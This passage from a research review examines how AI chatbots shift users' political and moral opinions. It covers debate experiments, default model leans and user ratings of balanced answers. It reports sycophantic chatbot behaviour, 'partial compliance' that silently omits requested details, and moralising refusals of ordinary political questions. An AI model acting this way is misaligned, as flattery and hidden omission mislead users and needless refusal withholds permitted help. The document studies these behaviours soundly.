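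The same debates did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Many debate experiments use AI judges because they are cheap, but these results suggest that AI judges are a poor guide to how people will respond.

### Two sides or two speakers

Compared with consultancy, debate adds an opposing case and a second speaker. Neither experiment tested a single model presenting both cases, so they can't show directly which addition helped. An older experiment makes it unlikely that the second speaker was the reason.

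In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had just over 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. All the chatbots in a conversation took the same side, agreeing with the participant on one topic and disagreeing on the other. They presented the same scripted arguments whatever their number, taking turns when there were three or five.

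When chatbots disagreed with participants, those who faced three chatbots moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' position on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from its position. The difference was statistically significant, although the arguments were identical.

Participants didn't find the arguments more convincing when more chatbots presented them. When the chatbots disagreed with participants, about a third of each group called the arguments convincing. But participants felt more pressure to go along with several chatbots than with one. On a seven-point scale, average felt pressure was 2.9 with one disagreeing chatbot and 3.8 with either three or five. One participant recalled a remark that three named chatbots all agreed, which "for a split second made me feel like an outsider."

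Adding more chatbots did not steadily increase their influence. When the chatbots disagreed with participants, five did not move opinions significantly more than one. Song, Tan and colleagues suggest that unanimous opposition from five chatbots felt pushy and made some people resist, but they did not test this explanation. When the chatbots agreed with participants, people became more polarised with five (+0.58 points) than with three (+0.13), with one in between (+0.25). The groups were small, and when the researchers analysed the two topics separately, the number of chatbots affected opinion change on only one.

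Still, the experiment gives no evidence that several speakers protect users from influence. If three chatbots argued for cutting police budgets and one argued against, users would hear both sides but might feel pressure to join the majority. Song, Tan and colleagues tested only unanimous groups, so the effect of an unevenly split group is unknown.

### Claims with a correct answer

Stray's objection to aiming for zero influence applies most clearly to factual claims like these, where a large change of mind can be a success. Accuracy is therefore a better measure in these experiments than how much people change their minds. Researchers can't score answers about police funding this way, because the question has no agreed correct answer.

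Some of the results probably carry over to political and moral questions. When judges had the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, about half of them switched, so a model can win people over to an assigned side even when the evidence is against it. A one-sided model might persuade people even more easily where no evidence could settle the question. But people may hold political and moral views more firmly than views about types of mask.

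It is less clear that debate would reduce influence on questions of value. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate reduced the movement rate only among people who started with the right answer.

| Answer before the session | Changed after debate | Changed after single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 15% | 31% |
| Wrong | 45% | 46% |

Among people who started with a wrong answer, debate changed minds about as often as the single adviser did. A likely reason is that one debater had better evidence, which helped some people keep a right answer and others abandon a wrong one. On a pure question of value, neither debater has this advantage. Two equally persuasive debaters might leave most people's opinions unchanged, or move many people in opposite directions. If one debater argued better, it might move people towards its side, as a single adviser would.

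The accuracy results are more relevant to the factual part of a policy disagreement than to the part about values. If two people disagree about police funding partly because one believes that response times rose in a city that changed its police funding, a debate could help them check that claim. They would still have to decide how much slower responses matter compared with better care for people in a mental health crisis.

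In both experiments with human judges, one of the two sides was always right, which isn't guaranteed in real debates. Elasky and Nakasako had AI judges assess debates about coding and reasoning problems. The debaters chose their own answers, so both could be wrong. Debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions, and the judges tended to endorse plausible arguments even when neither debater was right. People might do better, but a debate about whether to cut or keep a police budget could also distract them from a third option that neither debater defends.

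## Models given no stance still move opinions

In the debate experiments, researchers assigned each model a side. Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one without an assigned side, so they might expect it to be neutral. Models without an assigned side also moved opinions in experiments on feminism, American history and the 2024 presidential election. Researchers had not instructed these models to give both sides, so the results apply to default responses rather than balanced ones.

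### Talking to GPT-4o about feminism

The voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues compared a model given no stance on feminism with two models given opposite stances. It measured participants' opinions on a scale from 0 (feminism has "not gone far enough") to 10 (it has "gone too far"). Participants talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on average, while those in the control group only recorded a short statement.

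The three models received almost the same instructions. Those for the two models with a stance had two extra sentences, which named the position the model supported and asked it to maintain that position "if tenable". Neither sentence asked the model to persuade anyone.

The model with no stance moved opinions by −0.37 points compared with the control arm (95% confidence interval −0.66 to −0.09). The "too far" model moved them about as far in the opposite direction (+0.38), and the "not far enough" model moved them by −0.96.

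Rough arithmetic suggests that GPT-4o had a lean of its own. If it had no lean and argued both sides equally well, the two assigned stances should have moved opinions equally far in opposite directions, for a mean of zero. The actual mean was (−0.96 + 0.38) / 2 = −0.29. The result for the model with no stance, −0.37, is close to that mean and well within the margin of error. It is as if every conversation pushed people about 0.3 points towards "not far enough", and an assigned stance then added or subtracted 0.67 points.

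The model may not have caused that shift. The control group also moved towards "not far enough", by 0.22 points, after only a brief recording. If thinking about feminism tends to move people that way, ten minutes of conversation might move them further whatever the partner says. A control group that discussed feminism with another person for ten minutes would help separate the two explanations. Frantzi and colleagues also acknowledge that one side may have more good arguments available.

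The estimates above are for someone who started at the middle of the scale. In the group whose model was given no stance, each additional point towards "too far" in a person's starting opinion made the estimated shift 0.12 points more negative. Someone who started at 8 would move by about −0.73, and someone who started at 2 would hardly move. The model mostly affected people who disagreed with its apparent lean. This pattern is less certain than the average shift because it was not statistically significant under a method designed for scales with fixed ends.

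### Evidence, evasion and flattery

Frantzi and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to code all 452 transcripts for what the models did. The table shows the percentage of conversations with each feature.

| Feature of the conversation | No stance | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced new evidence | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Used cautious, softened language | 56% | 66% | 89% |
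| Changed the subject to avoid an argument | 27% | 21% | 55% |
| Addressed the user's initial reasons | 74% | 85% | 52% |
| Sycophantic | 98% | 87% | 87% |

In nearly three quarters of conversations, the model introduced "new evidence" (statistics, facts, examples or talking points that the user had not mentioned), even though it had no stance to defend. The researchers don't report which side this evidence supported, so it isn't clear whether one-sided evidence caused the shift. The coding of new evidence was also among the least reliable. Gemini agreed with one human coder on 84% of 19 test conversations and with the other on 79%.

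The "too far" model was more evasive. When users disagreed with it, it addressed their initial reasons in 24.5% of conversations, compared with 82.7% for the "not far enough" model. This may be why the "too far" model moved opinions less, although the researchers did not randomise how the models argued. If a model argues one side better than the other, a balanced answer could still be lopsided, even if it gives each side a paragraph of the same length.

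Gemini coded a conversation as sycophantic if it had at least two warning signs, such as five or more instances of praise or the model regularly dropping challenges when the user resisted. By this definition, a model can be sycophantic while disagreeing with the user. Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change (−0.05 points, p = 0.84), but only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.4 points, so an effect as large as the one in the arm where the model was given no stance is possible.

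An average effect is also a poor test of flattery, because flattery might push people on both sides further towards what they already believe. Frantzi and colleagues therefore checked whether the association depended on people's starting opinions, and found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.15). Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment provides stronger evidence because they randomised how sycophantic the chatbot was.

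Sycophancy was associated with a more pleasant experience. On scales from 0 to 10, people in sycophantic conversations rated the AI's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs and the conversation 1.70 points more persuasive. However, persuasiveness ratings did not differ significantly between the three arms, while the effects on opinion did. How persuasive people found a conversation was evidently a poor guide to how much it influenced them.

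### Having no stance is different from being balanced

The researchers did not instruct the model with no stance to present both sides. To make it balanced, they could have told it to include an argument for each side in every reply and give no verdict, then checked whether its replies did so. Song, Yang and colleagues gave their balanced chatbot instructions close to this.

When a model is given no stance, its training largely determines which facts it mentions, which of the user's remarks it praises and what it asks next. Suppose a user says that women still earn less than men. By default, the model might call this an important point, add a statistic about pay, and ask what else holds women back. This response takes no explicit position, but everything in it supports the view that progress toward equality for women has not gone far enough. In a balanced response, the model might add that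 people disagree about how much of the gap reflects discrimination and how much reflects differences in hours and occupations, then ask how the user sees it.

The −0.37 shift shows that leaving out a stance was not enough to prevent influence in this experiment. It doesn't show that balanced responses influence people, because no arm received them.

The result comes from one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Other models may lean less towards feminism, or lean against it. Support for women's equality is also a strong social norm in the UK, so after a long conversation about it, some participants may have given the answer that seemed more acceptable. The researchers asked for opinions immediately after the conversation and did not check whether the changes lasted.

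### Default summaries of history

In a preregistered experiment, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) at Yale and Rutgers tested the same model on different topics, with summaries to read instead of a conversation. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* reports the results from 1,912 Americans. They read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to establish ethnic studies departments.

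The researchers randomly assigned people to read summaries from Wikipedia or one of three kinds written by GPT-4o. For the default summaries, they told the model to act as a "historian and teacher". For the liberal and conservative ones, they used survey data to give it a set of political opinions. All the summaries were accurate and differed in framing. For example, a summary of the strike could emphasize the workers' solidarity or the disruption to the city.

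Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d) |
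|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. The midpoint of the two slanted results is (0.21 − 0.11) / 2 = +0.05, so the default result (+0.10) was again on the same side of zero as the midpoint. However, the effects are small, and the gap between the default and the midpoint could easily be due to chance.

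Wikipedia is a useful comparison because many people would otherwise have read it, but it is not a control arm or a balanced response. Shu and colleagues did not measure opinions beforehand or include a group that read nothing, so the experiment shows only that the two sources left readers with different average opinions. The default summaries may have made readers more liberal, or the Wikipedia summaries may have made them more conservative.

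The default summaries had no significant effect, relative to Wikipedia, on liberals, moderates or conservatives considered separately. Shu and colleagues report moderate statistical evidence of no effect in each group. But the overall effect is roughly an average of the effects in the three groups, so if it is real, those effects can't all be exactly zero. Most likely, each group was too small to reveal a difference of a tenth of a point, though the overall result could also be a false positive.

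The deliberately liberal summaries moved all three groups by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives (−0.17). Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own lean. In the feminism experiment, GPT-4o was also less effective when its assigned stance opposed its apparent lean.

The default summaries' liberal framing doesn't seem to come from the "historian and teacher" role. In further tests without readers, GPT-4o tended to write liberal-framed summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, even when the researchers left the role out.

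The researchers deliberately chose little-known events. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell says that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect, because people already hold firm views about them. That may be true of short summaries, but opinions did shift on feminism, which is also well known. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest and says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment can't test this because each person read the summaries only once.

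### Voters and chatbots in the 2024 election

In an older experiment, reported in *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested models on the choice between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, which most Americans already had views about. Biden had not yet withdrawn from the presidential race. They first had 18 models vote 100 times each in a simulated election, and 16 chose Biden every time. They then asked the same models about the two candidates' policies on 45 topics, without telling them to take a side.

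The default responses favoured Biden. The models refused 36% of questions about the negative effects of his policies, compared with 17% for Trump's. They refused 16% of questions about the positive effects of Biden's policies, compared with 21% for Trump's. Answers about positive effects averaged 170 words for Biden and 147 for Trump, while answers about negative effects averaged 144 words for Biden and 165 for Trump. This pattern only appears when one compares answers to matching questions, so someone who read a single answer could miss it.

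The training that teaches a model to follow instructions and act as an assistant probably contributed to the lean. Potter and colleagues compared three models with their base versions, which lacked this training. The base versions' answers also favoured Biden, but less strongly. The researchers could not tell which part of the training made the difference.

In one experiment, 695 registered voters each had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Before and after, they divided 100% between the candidates to show which way they leaned. Another 240 people wrote about the candidates instead. The researchers did not choose a side for the models, but they instructed them to include their "own subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies in every reply, so the answers were not ordinary default responses.

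All three chatbots favoured Biden on average, even with Trump supporters. Voters' average support for Biden rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. His lead over Trump among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, but this increase depends on only 36 people who changed their vote or moved into or out of the undecided group. By the paper's counts, about 135 of the 695 people (roughly 19%) changed their percentages at all.

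The table shows changes in support for Biden, in percentage points. The "compared with control" column adjusts for starting opinions, and the last two columns show unadjusted changes from before to after.

| Chatbot | Lean towards Biden | All voters, compared with control | Trump supporters | Undecided voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Strongest | +1.5 | +0.8 | +7.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Intermediate | +1.7 | +3.5 | +2.6 |
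| GPT-4 Turbo | Weakest | +2.3 | +3.3 | Not significant |

Each chatbot's effect differed significantly from the control group's, but the differences between chatbots were within the margin of error, so the chatbot with the weakest lean wasn't clearly less influential overall. It seems to have moved Trump supporters more than Llama 3 did, while Llama 3 moved undecided voters most. There were only 66 undecided voters across the three chatbots, though, and the models differed in much more than their lean.

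Biden supporters stayed at 93.1% on average. Many had started at 100%, so they couldn't move any further towards Biden on the scale. Some of the others moved towards Trump after the less slanted chatbots mentioned points in Trump's favour.

The control group makes these results more informative, but it was not formed by random assignment, unlike the groups in the feminism experiment. Potter and colleagues added it after the first 300 people had talked to the chatbots, and recruited most of its members on different days from everyone else. Its demographics and starting opinions were similar to those of the other participants. The researchers also note that the results may depend on the instructions they used and on how close the election was.

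### An attempt to remove the lean

Potter and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3.1 more neutral through representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity. They gave two versions of the model a total of 530 prompts, some asking for responses as a political independent and others as a Democrat. They then looked for the pattern of activity that best distinguished the two roles, and shifted the models towards the independent pattern as they answered new questions.

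The sample answers did become less left-leaning. The smaller model originally agreed that the rich should be taxed more to provide for the poor, and said that this could reduce inequality. The altered version chose "neither" and said there were valid arguments on both sides. The original declined to answer a question about the positive effects of Trump's immigration enforcement, while the altered version listed positive and negative effects. The altered version also listed both when asked only about the positive effects of Biden's policies, so it became more even-handed but followed the question less closely.

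The original model strongly disagreed that punishment should matter more than rehabilitation, while the altered version refused to take a stance. On the other question, the same adjustment had produced a nearly balanced response. Potter and colleagues chose the adjustment's strength by reading sample answers and left a fuller comparison for later work. No voters talked to the altered models, so the experiment can't show whether reducing the lean would also have reduced the shift towards Biden.

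## How users rate balanced answers compared with one-sided ones

User ratings of balanced answers matter to developers who want to make a model more even-handed, as Potter and colleagues tried to, because people who dislike these answers can switch to an assistant that agrees with them. Several studies have asked people how much they approve of balanced answers or trust an assistant that gives them. None measured whether opinions changed, so a high rating doesn't mean an answer had little influence.

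### How the ratings were collected

Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI responses on 20 political issues, and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. Each issue had ten questions, ranging from neutral ones, such as whether abortion should be legal, to ones worded as strong arguments for one side. Nearly all of the questions came from Reddit posts.

Each question had eight responses: five default ones, a conservative one, a liberal one and a balanced one. For each one-sided response, the researchers told GPT 5.4 to state that side's arguments as facts, without attributing them to supporters. For the balanced response, they gave the model both one-sided responses and had it shorten them to equal length. The order of the two sides varied.

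Each of the 7,434 participants took a position on four issues and read one randomly chosen response on each. After each response, they rated seven statements about it or the AI, such as "This AI response is fair", on a five-point scale, which gave 208,152 ratings in total.

The main results are based on how strongly users agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers scored answers from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", in steps of 0.25, and averaged them. An approval score of 0.70 therefore means that the average answer was slightly short of "agree" (0.75), not that 70% of people approved.

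Participants rated replies to a stranger's question and saw only one reply per issue, so nobody chose between a balanced answer and a one-sided one. People might be less patient with the other side's arguments when they ask the question themselves.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as the one with maximum equal approval. Finding it takes three steps:

1. Measure how much people on each side of the issue approve of each answer.
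2. Discard any answer that does worse than another answer with one side and no better with the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Replacing one of them with another always costs one side some approval.
3. From the answers on the frontier, choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides.

The table shows average approval scores across all 20 issues. "Conservative side" means the people who took the more conservative position on an issue, whatever their general politics. The researchers calculated the gaps from unrounded scores.

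| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Conservative (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Liberal (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 3 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
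| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0 |

The averages show why the second step is necessary. Grok's default response had as small a gap as the balanced one, but the second step removes it because both sides liked the balanced response more. Claude's default response passes the second step because the liberal side rated it 0.01 higher than the balanced one, but the third step removes it because its gap is larger.

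When the researchers applied these steps to each issue separately, the balanced response was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and had maximum equal approval on 12. Grok's average gap was small, but its responses leaned in different directions on different issues. They were more popular with the liberal side on abortion and universal basic income, for example, and with the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

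Stray and colleagues defend their definition of neutrality on the grounds that neutrality helps maintain trust. A mediator stays neutral so that both sides keep trusting the process, and the researchers want at least some AI models to be sources that opposing groups both trust. They also borrow the philosopher John Rawls's argument that people who didn't know which side they would be on would want a rule that treats the sides equally.

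They consider the objection that treating unequal groups equally can preserve the inequality between them. They reply that equal approval already gives a small group as much weight as a large one, that favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. They accept that it may sometimes be right to give one side's approval more weight.

Another difficulty is that approval depends partly on how people feel about AI. Suppose the conservative side rated everything an AI wrote 0.05 lower than the liberal side did. An even-handed answer might then score 0.65 with conservatives and 0.70 with liberals, and the rule would rank a slightly conservative answer above it. The balanced response's nearly equal scores give little sign of this problem here, but it could arise in a country where one side distrusts AI much more.

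### What each side gives up

Both conservatives and liberals rate a balanced response 0.06 lower in approval than one that argues only for their own side (0.68 compared with 0.74 for conservatives, and 0.69 compared with 0.75 for liberals). The difference is about 8%, or a quarter of one step on the five-point scale. Both groups rate a balanced response 0.21 higher than one that argues for the other side.

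On these numbers, a one-sided assistant would have higher average approval than a balanced one only if more than about 78% of its users were on its side. Suppose a developer gives everyone the same answer, and a share *p* of users is on the conservative side. Switching from the balanced response to the conservative one adds 0.06 × *p* to average approval and subtracts 0.21 × (1 − *p*). These amounts are equal when *p* = 0.21 / 0.27, or about 78%. The same calculation applies to the liberal response.

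An assistant with access to each user's position could raise its score to about 0.75 on both sides by agreeing with everyone. Approval ratings therefore still reward sycophancy, though by a fairly small amount.

Balance seems to reduce dislike more than it increases enthusiasm. Participants gave a very low average rating (0.25 or below across the seven statements) to 4% of balanced responses, 7% of default ones and 14% of one-sided ones. They gave a very high average rating (0.75 or above) to 42% of balanced responses, 37% of default ones and 34% of one-sided ones.

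On some issues, balance lowered approval much more. People who thought abortion should be illegal in all or most cases approved of the balanced response 26% less than of the response that argued their side. Among supporters of moving police funding to social services, approval was 14% lower. Each side always got a paragraph, so Stray and colleagues think these people objected to the other side being included at all. But these people may also have found their own side's paragraph weak. The researchers didn't vary the quality of the arguments, so they can't rule this out.

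Participants rated balanced responses almost as fair as ones that took their side, with agreement that the response was fair at most 2% lower on average. Stray and colleagues present this as encouraging because it suggests that balance has very little downside. It also means that people considered an answer with only their own side's arguments about as fair as one with both sides' arguments, much as participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study overlooked a slant they agreed with.

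### Telling a model to be neutral

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) studied political slant by asking people to compare answers from different models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

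The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) gives an example about whether to keep the death penalty. Without the instruction, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing it would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and participants thought it leaned left. With the instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that American states remain divided.

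People found the neutral answers less biased and better in quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model. Perceived left-wing slant fell most among Republicans, the Polarization Research Lab reports. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall describe the increase in Republicans' interest in using the models as modest.

This experiment compared neutral answers with default ones, not with answers that deliberately argued for a side. The PARETO scores allow the same comparison. The five default responses averaged 0.61 with the conservative side and 0.68 with the liberal side, while the balanced response scored 0.68 and 0.69. Nearly all the improvement came from the conservative side, which is consistent with the larger effect among Republicans. For liberals who use GPT, the balanced response would score slightly lower than the default, at 0.69 instead of 0.72.

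Harrison notes that the neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Some participants may have responded to this cautious tone more than to the arguments. If so, a developer could improve a model's ratings by adding cautious phrases to one-sided answers.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of the survey, which covered models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than slanted ones, even when the slant was towards their own party. He takes this as a sign that Americans don't want an AI that echoes their political views.

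In the PARETO scores, by contrast, each side gave its highest average approval to the response that argued its own case. The difference may come from how the researchers classified the answers. Stray and colleagues instructed a model to argue for a side, so they knew which responses were one-sided. Hall's study grouped answers by whether people perceived a slant. A Democrat who agrees with all of a left-leaning answer may call it unslanted and also rate it highly, while people notice a slant toward their own side only when it is fairly heavy-handed. People might therefore prefer both answers that seem unslanted to them and answers that take their side.

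### A news chatbot for people who distrust the news

In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) found that people who believe in conspiracy theories trusted a chatbot that showed them mainstream views, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Their chatbot, Infobot, offered eight news articles about climate change in random order. Four supported climate action and four opposed it, including two that described a secret plot by a powerful group. Participants picked headlines one at a time and read a summary of each article until they had read at least four. They then rated statements such as "I believe that this chatbot is trustworthy" from 1 to 7.

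The first study compared 84 Americans who scored high on a general measure of conspiracy belief with 93 who scored low, leaving out people in the middle. These two groups did not differ in whether they thought humans cause global warming, so the second study compared people with strong and weak beliefs in conspiracy theories about climate change.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Strong conspiracy beliefs | Weak conspiracy beliefs |
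|---|---|---|
| Trust, first study (177 people) | 5.48 | 4.39 |
| Intention to use, first study | 5.86 | 4.05 |
| Trust, second study (58 people) | 5.54 | 4.54 |
| Intention to use, second study | 6.09 | 4.91 |

Dubey and colleagues suggest that conspiracy believers feel the mainstream media ignore their views, so they appreciate a tool that includes them. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare Infobot with a one-sided chatbot, and conspiracy believers might have trusted any news chatbot more. In the first study, they were also younger, which may have made them more comfortable with the technology. The researchers also told participants before they used Infobot that news chatbots are designed to present a balanced selection, so the ratings may partly reflect that description.

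Infobot offered a balanced menu of articles, but each summary came from an article on one side, so its responses also weren't balanced in the sense used for the other experiments. Someone could read all four articles that opposed climate action and none of the others. In the first study, people with strong conspiracy beliefs chose mainstream articles 55% of the time, close to the 57% for people with weak beliefs. But they spent less time than people with weak beliefs on three of the four mainstream articles and on one of the four alternative ones. On one mainstream article, they spent an average of 13 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for the other group.

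The researchers asked participants about climate change only once, so they can't tell whether anyone's view changed. They recommend balanced news chatbots as a way to reduce polarisation, but their evidence shows only that people were willing to use one.

### Complaints of false balance

Some people dislike a balanced answer because they think one side doesn't deserve the space. In the PARETO study, an opponent of school vouchers, which use tax money to help parents pay for private schools, wrote of a balanced answer, "There are not two sides of this coin".

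Complaints of false balance were rare. Stray and colleagues used a language model to sort the written comments from people who gave a response a very low rating. About 10% of these comments on balanced responses made this complaint, compared with 6% of those on default responses. But only 4% of balanced responses got such a low rating. If each of the eight kinds of response was shown equally often, balanced responses got about 3,700 ratings, of which roughly 150 were very low and 15 included this complaint. Some people who gave middling ratings may have had the same complaint, but the researchers didn't sort their comments.

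A much more common complaint was that the balanced response was one-sided. This appeared in 45% of the comments from people who gave it a very low rating. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research on the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

The comment about vouchers expresses a firm view about what governments should pay for but doesn't identify a false claim in the response. Other people on both sides were fairly happy with what they read. Vouchers were among the issues with the most shared approval, and the best responses reached 0.70 on both sides.

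False balance is a more serious problem when evidence can settle the question. Dubey acknowledged this in an interview for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026). She said that scientists do not seriously dispute climate change, so the balance that made Infobot appealing could also help legitimise misinformation.

Hall gives a more extreme example in *AI's Political Architecture*. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was up to each person to decide. Hall argues that a model's answers should include the main perspectives when a question depends on values or the evidence is mixed, and make it clear when the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that deciding which questions are settled is very hard.

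Stray and colleagues would choose which positions to include by how many people hold them. One method they suggest sets a number of places in the answer and guarantees one to any large enough group of like-minded people. With four places, for example, a group would need a quarter of the population. This would keep out fringe views, but not a widespread false belief.

They expect maximum equal approval to help with false claims too, because people on the other side would object to misleading arguments and lower the answer's score. They have not tested this, and they chose all 20 of their issues because the disagreements are about values. The Infobot ratings suggest how it might work. People with weak conspiracy beliefs rated their trust in the chatbot about one point lower than believers did, so by the standard of equal approval, its selection of articles leaned towards the believers. If the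 articles caused that gap, a selection with fewer conspiracy claims might have come closer to equal trust, though it might also have lost some of the believers' goodwill.

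## How users react when an assistant declines to take a side

The balanced responses that people rated in the PARETO study left out only an endorsement, but an assistant can leave out much more. If someone asks whether abortion should be legal, it could refuse to discuss it, describe the law without giving an opinion, or present both sides' arguments and leave the choice to the user. The assistant declines to take a side in each case, but it gives the user very different material to consider.

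| Behaviour | Example | Facts | Arguments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the topic | I can't discuss abortion. | No | No | No |
| Giving information without an opinion | Abortion laws differ between American states, and some states ban it at almost every stage of pregnancy. | Yes | Few or none | No |
| Arguing both sides without an opinion | Supporters of legal abortion argue that women should control their own bodies. Opponents argue that a fetus has a right to life. I won't choose between them. | Some | Yes | No |

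A refusal gives the user no arguments to be persuaded by, but it may still convey a judgement. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), refusals embed moral judgements, and some openly criticise the request. A user whose question about abortion gets the same reply as a question about making weapons might conclude that asking was wrong. An assistant that gives information without an opinion can still favour one side through its choice of facts, as the neutral chatbot did when it described the Lacey Act. An assistant that argues both sides withholds only its endorsement, so any influence from the arguments remains.

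### What people think of refusals

Most user studies of refusals are about unsafe requests or questions the model can't answer, not politics. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), an early study with about 105 people, compared styles of refusal. People found brief refusals with no justification more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than informative ones.

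In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in which 480 Americans each rated eight replies. Participants were given a request and a motive to imagine. For example, they might imagine asking for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or as someone who wanted to use the jokes against a group of people. The reply followed one of five strategies: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offered a related topic, "partial compliance", or a full answer.

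In partial compliance, the assistant gives general information but leaves out the specific details requested, and doesn't say that anything is missing. People liked full answers best, but partial compliance lowered their ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and similar qualities by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Ratings for the other two kinds of refusal fell between those for partial compliance and flat refusal. The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings overall.

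On a political question, partial compliance would resemble a neutral reply without arguments, such as answering a question about police funding by describing how budgets work. People may like such replies partly because they don't notice that the assistant has avoided the question. A developer who cares about honesty might therefore prefer that the assistant refuse and explain why, even if users are less satisfied.

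Giving a reason doesn't always help, however. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans each read 18 questions and answers on subjects such as health and law. Each person saw zero, two or four refusals. The refusals came either alone or with a short explanation that the AI had found too little information or conflicting information. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

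| Refusals among the 18 answers | Satisfaction with refusals, no reason | Satisfaction with refusals, reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving reasons for refusing helped when refusals were rare. Among people who saw four refusals, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.111). If the same holds for politics, a polite explanation might satisfy someone who asks one political question a month but not someone who asks several a day.

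Participants were also less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they could tell on average that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Refusing did not make the AI seem more careful either, since people who had seen refusals did not rate its other answers as more accurate. But Nahar and colleagues left out polarising topics such as politics and religion. Someone who asks a factual question is missing an answer, while someone who asks about abortion may not expect an AI to settle it and might mind a refusal less.

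Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used real conversations to estimate whether people leave after a refusal. Because a model's replies are partly random, it can refuse a request on one occasion and answer a nearly identical one on another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case. The analysis covered risky requests to 15 models, many of them now old. He could estimate the effect precisely for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

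Continuing the conversation is an imperfect sign of satisfaction, because some people send another message only to repeat their request. Kireyev also cites about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary replies won 36%.

These penalties look much larger than the small penalty for balanced answers in the PARETO study, although the measures and topics differ too much for an exact comparison. A developer who wants an assistant to stay out of political arguments would probably annoy fewer people by having it present both sides than by having it refuse.

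### Advice with and without reasons

Whether an assistant influences users less when it withholds a verdict depends on how much of its influence comes from the verdict and how much from its arguments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tried to separate the two with a well-known moral dilemma. The question is whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley, which would kill him but save five people.

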